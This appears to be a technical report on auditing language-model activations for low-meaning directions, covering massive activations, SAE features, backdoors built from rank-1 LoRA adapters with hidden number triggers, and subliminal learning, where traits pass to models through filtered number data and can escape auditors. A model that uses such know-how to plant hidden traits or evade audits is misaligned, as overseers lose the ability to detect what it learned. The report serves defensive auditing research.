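# Auditing a Language Model's Activations for Anomalous Directions with Little Semantic Content

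## Activation directions, semantic content and what counts as an anomaly

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To make the prediction, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Training can add a component to these activations that changes the model's output but does not match any concept a reader could name. An auditor looking for such components examines the model's activations, and often its weights, as well as its answers, because a question-and-answer test reveals only the behaviours that the tester thinks to ask about.

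### The residual stream and directions in it

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks through which every token passes in order. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token on its own. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every block reads from and adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the transformer's main communication channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step as

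hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ))

where hᵢ is the vector that arrives at block i, norm rescales it to a standard length, and Fᵢ is the block's own computation. Because each step only adds, a large contribution from an early block stays in the stream until a later block cancels it. After the last block a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

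A direction is a vector of length 1 with as many coordinates as the activation. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same way).

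In a toy model with four coordinates, the activation h = (1, 2, 2, 4) has a projection of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 on the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The length of h is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, so the cosine between h and u is 2.2/5 = 0.44. Adding 5u to h gives (4, 6, 2, 4), whose projection on u is 7.2, which is 5 more than before. Subtracting 2.2u from h gives (−0.32, 0.24, 2, 4), whose projection on u is zero. Researchers call this last operation removing, or ablating, the direction.

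A cosine of 0.44 between two random directions is common in four dimensions but extremely unlikely in thousands. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. In d dimensions, the squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model used in many of this field's experiments, has activations of 3,584 numbers, and 1/√3584 is about 0.017. Two random directions in that space would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 about twice in a billion tries.

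Unlike random vectors, real activations are anisotropic, which means that the residual-stream vectors of randomly paired tokens tend to point in similar directions, as the *Primer* notes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the change that further training made in a model pointed along the vector for a given trait. Control models, whose training data had no connection with the trait, still scored about 0.1. Under the formula, that score would be almost impossible, but it was the background level in these experiments. So 1/√d is the noise floor for an idealised space, and an auditor also needs a control from real models. Subtracting the average activation from both vectors before comparing them removes some of the shared component. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*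 (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) does this in some of its measurements.

### Where the directions come from

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is usually the difference between two mean activations. For example, Blank and colleagues made a vector for liking cats by running a model on a set of prompts under the standing instruction "You love cats.", running it again on the same prompts under a neutral instruction, and subtracting one mean activation from the other.

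Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, narrower dataset. It changes the weights, the stored numbers that the model uses to compute its activations. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains only an addition to it, called an adapter, which is the product of a tall matrix and a wide one. For a square matrix of width 3,584, an adapter of rank 8 has 57,344 trainable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in the original. At rank 1, the adapter consists of two vectors, a and b. For an input x, it contributes b multiplied by the projection of x on a. It therefore reads along one direction and writes along another, which makes it a clear example of training adding a direction to a model.

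A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, and the trigger is the feature of the input that sets it off. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 48 backdoors out of rank-1 adapters. In one, the three-digit code 864 made the model produce phrases about Sleeping Beauty. The 16 adapters with number triggers fired on 95.3% of new prompts containing their code, 4.5% of prompts with a near-miss code and 0.1% of prompts with other codes. A tester who did not know the code would be unlikely to find the behaviour by chance.

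Steering vectors and backdoors start from an idea a person already had, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate directions without one. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. For each activation, its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which several of the studies below use, commonly have about 16,000 features per layer.

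### Three tests of semantic coupling

Semantic coupling is the extent to which an auditor can tie a direction to a nameable concept. The evidence comes from the texts that activate the direction (the text test), the output words it promotes (the word test), and how the model's behaviour changes when someone adds or removes the direction (the behaviour test). A direction can pass one test and fail the others.

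For the text test, a researcher collects the passages with the highest projection onto the direction and looks for what they share. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that passes easily because it fires on the word "primary". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes "nullspace" features near the end of Gemma 2 2B that fail because the tokens they fire on have no readable pattern.

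A failure can also come from the search. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write texts that activate any direction it receives, and applied it to the reading directions of their backdoors. Of the generated texts, 69% named the trigger when it was a theme such as Norway or violins, but none did when it was a number. For numbers, a search through as many as ten million passages of web text reached only 5%. Yet each of the number directions responds to a definite piece of text, though not one that anyone would find by looking for a topic.

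The word test usually relies on the logit lens, which passes a direction through the unembedding as if it were a final activation and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. Another feature in Arad and colleagues' study clearly passes, with "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" on its list. The nullspace features fail this test too, because their lists consist mostly of under-trained tokens, which rarely appeared in the training data. Some features in Gemma 2 2B pass even though they have nothing to do with what the text is about. They are easy to name because they promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens begin with R.

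The hair feature does well in the behaviour test. When amplified to the right strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The "primary" feature had no effect at low and medium strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A vector with a meaningful origin can also fail the test. Blank and colleagues built vectors from instructions to love sixteen different animals, and in Qwen2.5-7B the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs made the model name the animal 0.0% of the time. These vectors may still change something else, since the measure counts only answers to questions about preferences. Blank and colleagues did not score random vectors on behaviour because there was no trait to look for.

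Arad and colleagues measure this disagreement with two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the rank-weighted probability of the best-placed of those 20 tokens. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 on input and 0.000005 on output, while the hair feature scores 0 and 0.81. An input score of 0 means that the feature does not fire on the words it promotes, though it may still fire on something recognisable. Across 6,800 randomly chosen features from two models, high input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third, and few features had both. An auditor who reads only activating texts will therefore often misjudge what a direction does. *SAEExplainer*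 (2026), which scores written descriptions of features on both input and output, adds a useful control to the output test by comparing the steered text with text from randomly chosen features.

Directions whose meaning changes from one text to another are harder to classify. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found pairs of opposite features that seemed to follow the topic of the current passage, such as casino facts versus the search for a buyer in one text and healthcare versus a press conference in another. They steered the model along such pairs and had a second model judge which member of the pair the result resembled. The second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. These directions have semantic content within a given text but no fixed label, though Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not rule out a general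 property that is hard to describe.

The nullspace features are the best example of a direction that can't be explained by texts or words but still matters. The unembedding maps some directions almost to zero, so writing along them has almost no direct effect on any token's score, but it does make the residual vector longer. The final normalisation then divides the vector by a larger number, which shrinks every score in proportion and makes the probabilities more even. The model becomes less confident, while its ranking of words stays nearly the same. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out this mechanism for individual neurons in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 7B in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then saw it in their SAE features. Removing one pair lowered the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and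 the effect shrank substantially when they held the normalisation constant. Other features in the same subspace had a negligible effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

### Directions with little meaning in healthy models

The confidence mechanism arose from ordinary training, which produces many directions that have little to do with any topic. Some of these directions are very large.

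The most conspicuous examples are massive activations, where "activation" means a single number rather than the whole list. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values of about 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2. These values appeared in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, whatever the text was about. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five standard question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting the same four to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the text.

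In the later account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the spikes come from one or two early feed-forward blocks that, for certain coordinates, behave roughly like λ(s·h)². The block squares the incoming vector's projection on one direction s and multiplies the result by a very large λ. The first token of a text has no earlier token to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it every time, and this lines it up with s. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.4% of vocabulary entries produced a spike when they came first, and they rarely did so anywhere else. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace what triggers the spikes to a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input. Removing the spikes from a trained model makes it collapse, but a model can learn to work without them if it is trained that way from the start. When Sun, Canziani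 and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation after each block, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520 and the model predicted text slightly better.

Outlier dimensions, a separate phenomenon, are coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs rather than at just a few tokens. *BERT Busters* (2021) showed that disabling a handful of them, less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, significantly disrupts the model. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments lies in the top 1% of all values in the layer. By that rule, the last layers of eight models had between 4 and 38 outliers each. Zeroing the 38 in Qwen-14B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing 38 random coordinates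 changed it by at most 0.1 points. When all but the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B were zeroed, the model predicted "the" 15,272 times. The dimensions make common words more likely, which is a sensible default that isn't tied to any topic. The pattern is not universal, since removing the dimensions hardly mattered in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B.

A token's position also affects its activation. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits each activation into an overall mean, an average effect of the token's position, an average effect of the surrounding text, and a remainder. In GPT-2, the positional part occupied about 11 dimensions, was nearly as strong as the mean-centred activations themselves (a ratio of 0.84), and was almost perpendicular to the part that reflects topic, with an average cosine near 0.05. In Llama 2, the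 positional part was much weaker, with ratios between 0.07 and 0.21, and less cleanly separate.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues give the fullest recent inventory of such directions. They studied features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Besides the letter, context and confidence features above, they found some that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. They could explain fewer than half of the features they studied. The unexplained ones are in Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary released model under no suspicion.

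### What counts as an anomaly

An auditor therefore cannot treat lack of meaning or large activations as a sign of a fault. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3, another regular Google release, exceeded the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format with a maximum of about 65,500. This produced infinities during use and fine-tuning. An interaction between successive normalisation layers caused the large activations.

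In this report, a direction is anomalous if a model's activations along it depart from a stated baseline, so whether a direction counts as anomalous can depend on the baseline chosen. For example, a massive activation is ten thousand times as large as the other activations in its layer, but it may be entirely normal compared with activations on first tokens in other texts, or with the same model's activations a month earlier.

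The choice of baseline matters even when another model is available for comparison. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made at the start and during training. Three such runs of Pythia-410m had no coordinate in common among the three with the largest activations in each run. Within one run, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. An earlier version of the same model is therefore a better baseline than a run with a different seed, which would make harmless coordinates look anomalous. Differences from an earlier version can also be harmless. In the same study, the median size of activations fell by 11% over a stretch of training at a constant learning rate because of weight decay, the shrinking of weights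 that most training includes.

### The auditor's access and the three tasks

An auditor's choice of baseline depends on what he has besides the suspect model (the model under audit). The table lists the main possibilities, and an auditor may have several of them or none.

| Available to the auditor | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A reference model, often the version before fine-tuning | Subtracting its activations or weights from the suspect model's |
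| The training data | Inspecting the examples, and measuring activations on the inputs that shaped the model |
| Trusted inputs | Recording the suspect model's normal range, then flagging departures from it |
| Examples of the trigger | Comparing activations with and without the trigger |
| A guess at the trait | Building a steering vector for the trait and looking for that vector in the suspect model |

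Blank and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no semantic relation to it. Computing the average activation difference between a fine-tuned model and its reference model required both models and a set of prompts, but no knowledge of what the fine-tuning had taught. Computing the trait vector required the reference model and the name of the trait. They needed both results to compute the cosine between them, which had a background level of 0.1. They knew the trait because they had chosen it, but an outside auditor usually would not know it and so could not compute this cosine.

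Which of three tasks is feasible also depends on access: noticing, locating or interpreting. Noticing means establishing that something departs from the baseline, and it produces an alarm or a score. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. Locating means producing the direction as a vector that others can test by adding or removing it. Interpreting means saying what the direction does, specifically enough that further texts or behaviour could contradict it.

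Success at one task does not ensure success at the others. The infinities in Gemma 3 were easy to detect, but an infinity does not show which part of the network produced it. Anyone who has the adapter for a number-triggered backdoor can copy the reading direction from its weights, so the direction is trivial to locate, but none of the generated texts named the code. An auditor's steering vector for a guessed trait has a name before the audit begins, but the suspect model may never have learned anything like that trait.

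## How training on unrelated data writes a direction into a model

Subliminal learning is the clearest known case of training that changes a model's activations through data with no visible connection to the change. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), which *Nature* published in 2026 under a different title, describes the effect. In the main experiment, researchers instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model on those lists, and it learned to prefer owls even though the lists contained no words.

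### From a prompted teacher to a changed student

The experiment has three stages. The researchers first take an ordinary model, called the reference model, and add a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. Blank and colleagues used one that began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." With this prompt, the model is called the teacher, and the researchers ask it thousands of times to continue a short series of random numbers.

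Next they discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. Blank and colleagues also had a second language model look for hidden references to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives or the series 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard character code. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model, the student, on the requests and the remaining replies. They never give the student the cat instruction. Finally, they ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

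In this experiment, Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and 67.7% afterwards, on average over six runs. The runs varied a good deal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced most such variation to the random seed used to generate the numbers, and much less to the training seed.

The same numbers had almost no effect on other models. When Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on them, the rate of cat answers changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also failed both ways. The signal in the numbers must therefore depend on details of one particular set of weights, which would explain why neither a person nor another model can read it.

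The trait can be broader than a favourite animal. A student trained only on numbers from a haiku-loving teacher described a river in three short lines of verse, and a student of a pirate teacher introduced itself as Captain Jack. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they used code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

Students often acquire a less precise version of the trait their teacher was given. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each student's training raised the probability of 30 possible answers, including the teacher's own trait. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher told to love emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers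 that hated them. Students of the cat-haters named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, against 42% for students of the cat-lovers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, with 3% for students of the haters and 65% for students of the lovers. Because students sometimes acquire the topic without the opinion, an auditor who sees a student praising cats can't infer that its teacher liked them.

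### The same shift in teacher and student

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by a single steering vector, which the system prompt in effect adds to the teacher's activations and which training then adds to the student's. They define two vectors:

v_teacher = mean over x of [ h_ref(trait prompt + x) − h_ref(neutral prompt + x) ]

v_student = mean over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_ref(neutral prompt + x) ]

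Here x is a request for numbers, and h is the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's reply. The first formula gives the change in h when only the instruction changes. The second is an ordinary activation difference between a suspect model and its reference, because only the weights change.

Blank and colleagues computed the cosine between v_teacher and the student's shift at checkpoints during training, averaged over all layers. The cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps for every trait, while for students of a neutral teacher it stayed near the background of 0.1. Some of this similarity isn't specific to cats, because any instruction to love something shifts the activations on number requests in much the same way. They therefore subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. Afterwards, the cosine was still high for matching teachers and students and typically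 near 0 for mismatched pairs.

They also intervened on both the teacher and the student, because a high cosine does not show that the vector causes the behaviour. Removing v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers left the students with almost no preference, whereas adding v_teacher to the teacher without the prompt did give them the preference. Adding v_student to the reference model made it name cats more often. Replacing the student's projection on v_student with the reference model's, which is gentler than setting it to zero, removed over half of the trait.

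These tests support a large role for one vector, but Blank and colleagues chose layers and strengths separately for each test, which allows more flexibility than "a single direction" suggests. In the main Qwen experiment, for example, they took v_student from layer 10 and added it at every layer. They also report that the vector does not fully reproduce the student's preference. The cat prompt reduced the model's loss on the teacher's numbers by 0.141 per token, and adding v_teacher at the reply marker recovered 0.045 of that, about a third. So the prompt also affects the numbers in other ways, although the student may not need those effects to learn the preference.

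The account held up better in other settings, including code, paraphrased text in Llama 3.1 8B (an open model from Meta), and a teacher that had acquired its preference for cats from 400 fine-tuning examples. Students of that teacher answered "cat" only 19.2% of the time. Adding their v_student to the reference model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

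The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across sixteen animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.752 between how often the reference model, Qwen, named an animal under steering and how often a student named it after training. The four animals that Qwen never named under steering did not transfer at all. The peacock vector steered well, but the trait did not transfer in the usual two passes through the data. It did transfer after ten, so a failed transfer may mean that training stopped too early.

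### A random vector also transfers

If students copied the vector because it means "cats", they should not copy a meaningless vector. Blank and colleagues tested this by replacing the system prompt with a vector of their choice. They added one vector per teacher at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B and had each teacher write 100,000 number sequences. They used three random vectors, three randomly selected SAE features, five vectors for recognisable styles such as pirate speech or Shakespearean English, and two weak style vectors, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which produced the style in less than a fifth of the teacher's answers.

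All the students learned their teacher's vector. The cosine between the vector and the shift in the student's activations at the steered layer passed 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps, even for random vectors. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, that is about thirty times the typical cosine between unrelated random directions. The students also predicted steered text better than the reference model did. At a later layer, their activations had changed in the same direction as the steered teacher's, and much less in the direction of a teacher steered with a different vector.

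Students of the strong style vectors wrote in the style about as much as the reference model did when steered. Students of the weak style vectors also learned the vector but mostly kept their normal style. The random vectors had no trait to transfer.

The random-vector experiment is the cleanest controlled example of an installed direction without semantic content, because the direction came from a random number generator and nobody attached a concept to it. The random SAE features are a less clean example, because some may well have had a meaning. Conditions in the random-vector experiment were favourable, with ten times as much data as in the cat experiment and ten passes through it. Nobody looked for behavioural effects of the random vectors, so the experiment does not show that such a direction is harmless.

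Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that students also copy a vector's location. They trained vectors to make a teacher produce a chosen word or sentence and added them over a limited range of layers. In four models, the student's shift was most similar to the vector near the layers where they added it, and this peak in similarity moved when they moved the range. Subtracting the vector in the teacher instead of adding it generally reversed the student's shift.

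### Why imitation moves a student along the vector

A simplified calculation shows why meaning is unnecessary. Suppose that the steering takes place just before the unembedding W, and ignore the final normalisation. The reference model's token scores are then Wh and the teacher's are W(h + v). Let p be the reference model's probabilities and q the teacher's. When a student that starts as the reference model trains on the teacher's replies, the average training step pushes h in the direction Wᵀ(q − p). The overlap between that push and v is

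v · Wᵀ(q − p) = (Wv) · (q − p)

This overlap is never negative, because probability moves towards the tokens whose scores v raises. For example, if three number tokens start with equal probability, and v raises the score of the first by 1, leaves the second alone and lowers the third by 1, the teacher's probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the overlap is 0.332 + 0.243 = 0.575. The overlap is zero only if v changes every score by the same amount, in which case the teacher's probabilities are the same as the reference model's.

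The calculation also shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference for an animal. A vector for loving cats raises the score of "cat" and, because of chance features of the weights, the scores of certain numbers. The filter removes the word "cat" but leaves those numbers. A student that moves along the vector to fit the numbers also becomes more likely to answer "cat". In another model, the same vector would affect the scores of different numbers, so training on them would move the student in a different direction. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen teachers with the same traits.

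Blank and colleagues measured this effect in a real model. They averaged the gradient (the direction in which a small change alters the training loss fastest) separately over 1,024 replies from a cat-loving teacher and 1,024 from a neutral one. The difference between the two averages had a small but consistent component along v_teacher.

### Which numbers carry the signal

Two older explanations focus on individual tokens. A model has far more tokens than activation dimensions, so it cannot raise one token's score without raising some others. In *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (2025), Amir Zur and colleagues argue that "owl" and "087" are entangled in this way, so a teacher that prefers owls produces 087 more often, and training on 087 makes the student more likely to say "owl". As evidence, they showed that a prompt containing 087 can make a model favour owls.

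Simon Schrodi and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). Transfer persisted when they trained students only on numbers not entangled with the animal, as Blank and colleagues report. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Hiding those positions from the student during training mostly removed the transfer.

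Zhao and Zhong used the same students to compare two measures based on entangled tokens with one based on vectors. For each pair of traits, they tested how well each measure predicted the effect of one teacher's numbers on the other trait's probability. Over twelve settings in Qwen2.5-7B, the two entanglement measures' correlations with actual transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, and most were close to zero. Adding the teacher's prompt vector to the untrained model predicted transfer better, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81.

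Divergence tokens are consistent with the vector account. In the calculation above, the push on the student is zero wherever q equals p, so all of it comes from positions where steering changes the teacher's choice. Schrodi and colleagues locate the signal in the data, and the steering vector describes what the student learns from it.

### Optimisers, LoRA and the system prompt

The weak push along the vector matters only if it accumulates during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. Blank and colleagues found that training with Adam transferred the love of cats but training with SGD did not, even when they adjusted the learning rate so that both reached a similar training loss.

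They blame a small share of the LoRA parameters, whose very large gradients dominate the SGD updates and outweigh the common push. To test this, they froze the tenth of the parameters to which Adam gave the smallest steps, applied a single scale to the rest, and trained with SGD. The preference transferred, so keeping a few parameters from dominating the updates was apparently enough.

Their stronger claim, that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam is necessary, has not held up. Nief and colleagues obtained similar transfer with Adam, SGD and the newer optimiser Muon, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result in the same setting. Morgulis and Hewitt then transferred traits with SGD after an extensive search for suitable settings. However, they used steered teachers, which give a stronger signal than prompted ones.

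The evidence is mixed on whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues trained students with adapters of different ranks and found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For cats, transfer peaked at rank 8. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, had no effect, and Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no preference transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. But when they steered the teacher with a vector, fully fine-tuned students still learned it, with cosines above 0.3.

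Morgulis and Hewitt have since found transfer without LoRA, in fully fine-tuned students of steered teachers. They also cite Feng (2026), who found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and amount of data suited that rank. Amjith and colleagues used prompted teachers and 100,000 number sequences, ten times the usual amount. On average, training multiplied the probability of the trait's name by about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256. They also fully fine-tuned two students of cat-loving teachers and used them to interpret the prompts of an image generator. The share of pictures with cats rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for the LoRA students. LoRA at a moderate rank seems to make the effect easy to produce with common settings, and full fine-tuning does not seem to prevent it.

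More important for an audit, Nief and colleagues found that a student's learned preference can depend on the system prompt. They trained students under Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. With a rank-8 adapter, the cat student named cats in 39.0% of answers under that prompt, 2.6% with an empty prompt and 1.0% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Most of the preference remained when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", and very little remained when they switched it on everywhere else. An auditor who tests the student under a different system prompt could easily miss the preference.

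The adapters were close to a single direction. Nief and colleagues split each one into a sum of rank-1 parts, and for adapters below rank 64 the largest part alone reproduced most of the effect. When they copied the outputs of the student's early feed-forward blocks into the reference model under the ChatGPT prompt, the preference appeared there too, at many of the token positions they tried. So the word "Qwen" activates the signal in the student, but the signal can also produce the preference under a different prompt.

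### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) agree that the numbers carry an accidental signal but dispute that a prompted teacher passes on a steering vector.

Their evidence that the signal is accidental comes from adding random noise to each model's weight matrices and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of each matrix's own in Google's first-generation Gemma 2B and 15% in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise should weaken the signal if the numbers reflected learned associations, such as cats and the number 9, but strengthen it if they reflected accidental connections, because noise should add more of those. Over ten seeds, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Llama had less room to improve because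 students of its prompted teachers already named the target animal almost every time.

The result is suggestive, but Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test. They did not give teacher and student different noise, which would have shown whether the two must share the same accidental connections. They also compare the teacher to a random network, in which prompts about tigers and lions need not lead to similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's measurements count against this comparison. Related traits shifted their teachers' number choices in similar ways, and in all 30 conditions transfer was stronger within groups of related traits than between groups. Accidental connections could still produce this pattern, because similar activations passing through the same connections can produce similar numbers.

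Hadley and Gultepe addressed the dispute about vectors by training students of steered and prompted teachers to prefer the same animals. In the students of steered teachers, the average activation difference closely matched the teacher's steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the vector had been added. The students of prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as well, but their activation differences resembled the steering vector only slightly, in the last few layers. In a second experiment, Hadley and Gultepe froze the reference model and trained only a single vector on the numbers. This vector transferred the preference better than a full adapter did when trained on steered data, but failed to transfer it when trained on prompted data.

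The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the conflict.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B | First-generation Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Number sequences | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| LoRA | Rank 8, scaling factor 32 | Rank 8, scaling factor 8 |
| Target vector | Shift that the system prompt causes on number requests | Activation for "Tell me about" the animal, minus the average for 55 animals |
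| Where they measure the student | The reply marker or all prompt tokens | The tokens of the number list |

The choice of model is an unlikely cause, because Blank and colleagues also found a vector behind the transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, although they used paraphrased text instead of numbers. The LoRA settings are also an unlikely cause, because they got the same outcome at ranks from 8 to 64 and with two scaling factors, though both factors were above 8.

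The target vector is a better candidate. The shift that "You love cats" causes on a request for numbers includes every effect the instruction has on the model in that situation, while a vector computed from questions about cats mostly represents the topic. Amjith and colleagues compared one set of students, all with prompted teachers, against both kinds of target. The students' average shift had a cosine of 0.63 with the shift from the teacher's prompt, but only 0.077 with a concept direction computed from pictures of the trait and of similar things. A student's shift can therefore be close to the one its teacher's prompt causes and still look almost unrelated to the concept direction.

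Much of the 0.63 is common to all the traits, since the prompt shifts for different traits had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another. After Amjith and colleagues subtracted the average over the three traits in each category, the student's cosine was 0.31 with its own teacher and −0.15 with the other two. The negative figure follows from the positive one, because three vectors with their average removed add up to zero, so it is not separate evidence. But each of the 30 students was closest to its own teacher, which would be very unlikely by chance. The prompted students had thus learned a modest trait-specific part of the prompt's shift.

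Where the direction is measured may also contribute to the difference. Hadley and Gultepe added their steering vector at every token, including the numbers, and then measured it in the student at the number tokens. A prompted student could carry its signal mainly at the prompt and template tokens, where Nief and colleagues found it, and Hadley and Gultepe's measurement would largely miss it. In the students of Amjith and colleagues, the shift at image tokens had a cosine of 0.35 with the shift at text tokens, so the direction depends on which tokens are measured.

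Neither difference explains why a vector trained on prompted data failed, since that test measured behaviour and did not use a target vector. Hadley and Gultepe argue that a prompt changes the activations at every layer, and that a single added vector may not imitate this well enough. Their trained vector acted at only one layer. Blank and colleagues trained a full adapter and then obtained their vectors by subtraction, so an effective vector may exist that direct training on the numbers does not find.

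Two experiments would narrow the gap. One would compare Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students with the shift from their teachers' prompts, measured at the prompt tokens. The other would train a single vector on Blank and colleagues' prompted cat data. Neither group reports having run them. For now, an auditor who searches for a suspected trait with a vector built from ordinary questions about it could find almost nothing, even if the student has the trait.

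## What can be seen in the data and in training checkpoints

An auditor can sometimes start work before the model is finished. If the training data is available, the auditor can run it through the reference model before training begins and look for signs of what a model would learn from the data. Access to checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) lets the auditor measure how the activations shift from one checkpoint to the next.

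### Activations and gradients on suspect data

Hadley and Gultepe tried the first approach on number sequences from teachers they had steered towards an animal. They ran 512 of a teacher's sequences and 512 control sequences, which the same model had written without steering, through the untrained model and took the difference between the mean activations. They also computed the mean gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, which shows how training on the suspect sequences would shift them. Then they took the cosine between each result and the steering vectors for several animals, including the one the teacher had used.

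The mean activation difference had no visible relation to the vector for the teacher's own animal. Its logit-lens tokens were unreadable, and steering with it had no coherent effect on the model's favourite animal. In Gemma 2B, the mean gradient clearly correlated with the vector for the teacher's own animal, and steering with the gradient moderately increased the preference for that animal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was weaker and steering had no coherent effect. Even in Gemma, the signal was too faint for any animal word to appear among the gradient's top logit-lens tokens.

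The simplified calculation from the previous section suggests why gradients work better here. It showed that the training push Wᵀ(q − p) overlaps with the steering vector, where p and q are the token probabilities without and with steering. If each sequence is a single number token, the average activation difference is instead

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation when the model reads token i. Nothing forces this sum to overlap with the vector, because aᵢ depends on how the model reads a number and not on why the teacher chose it.

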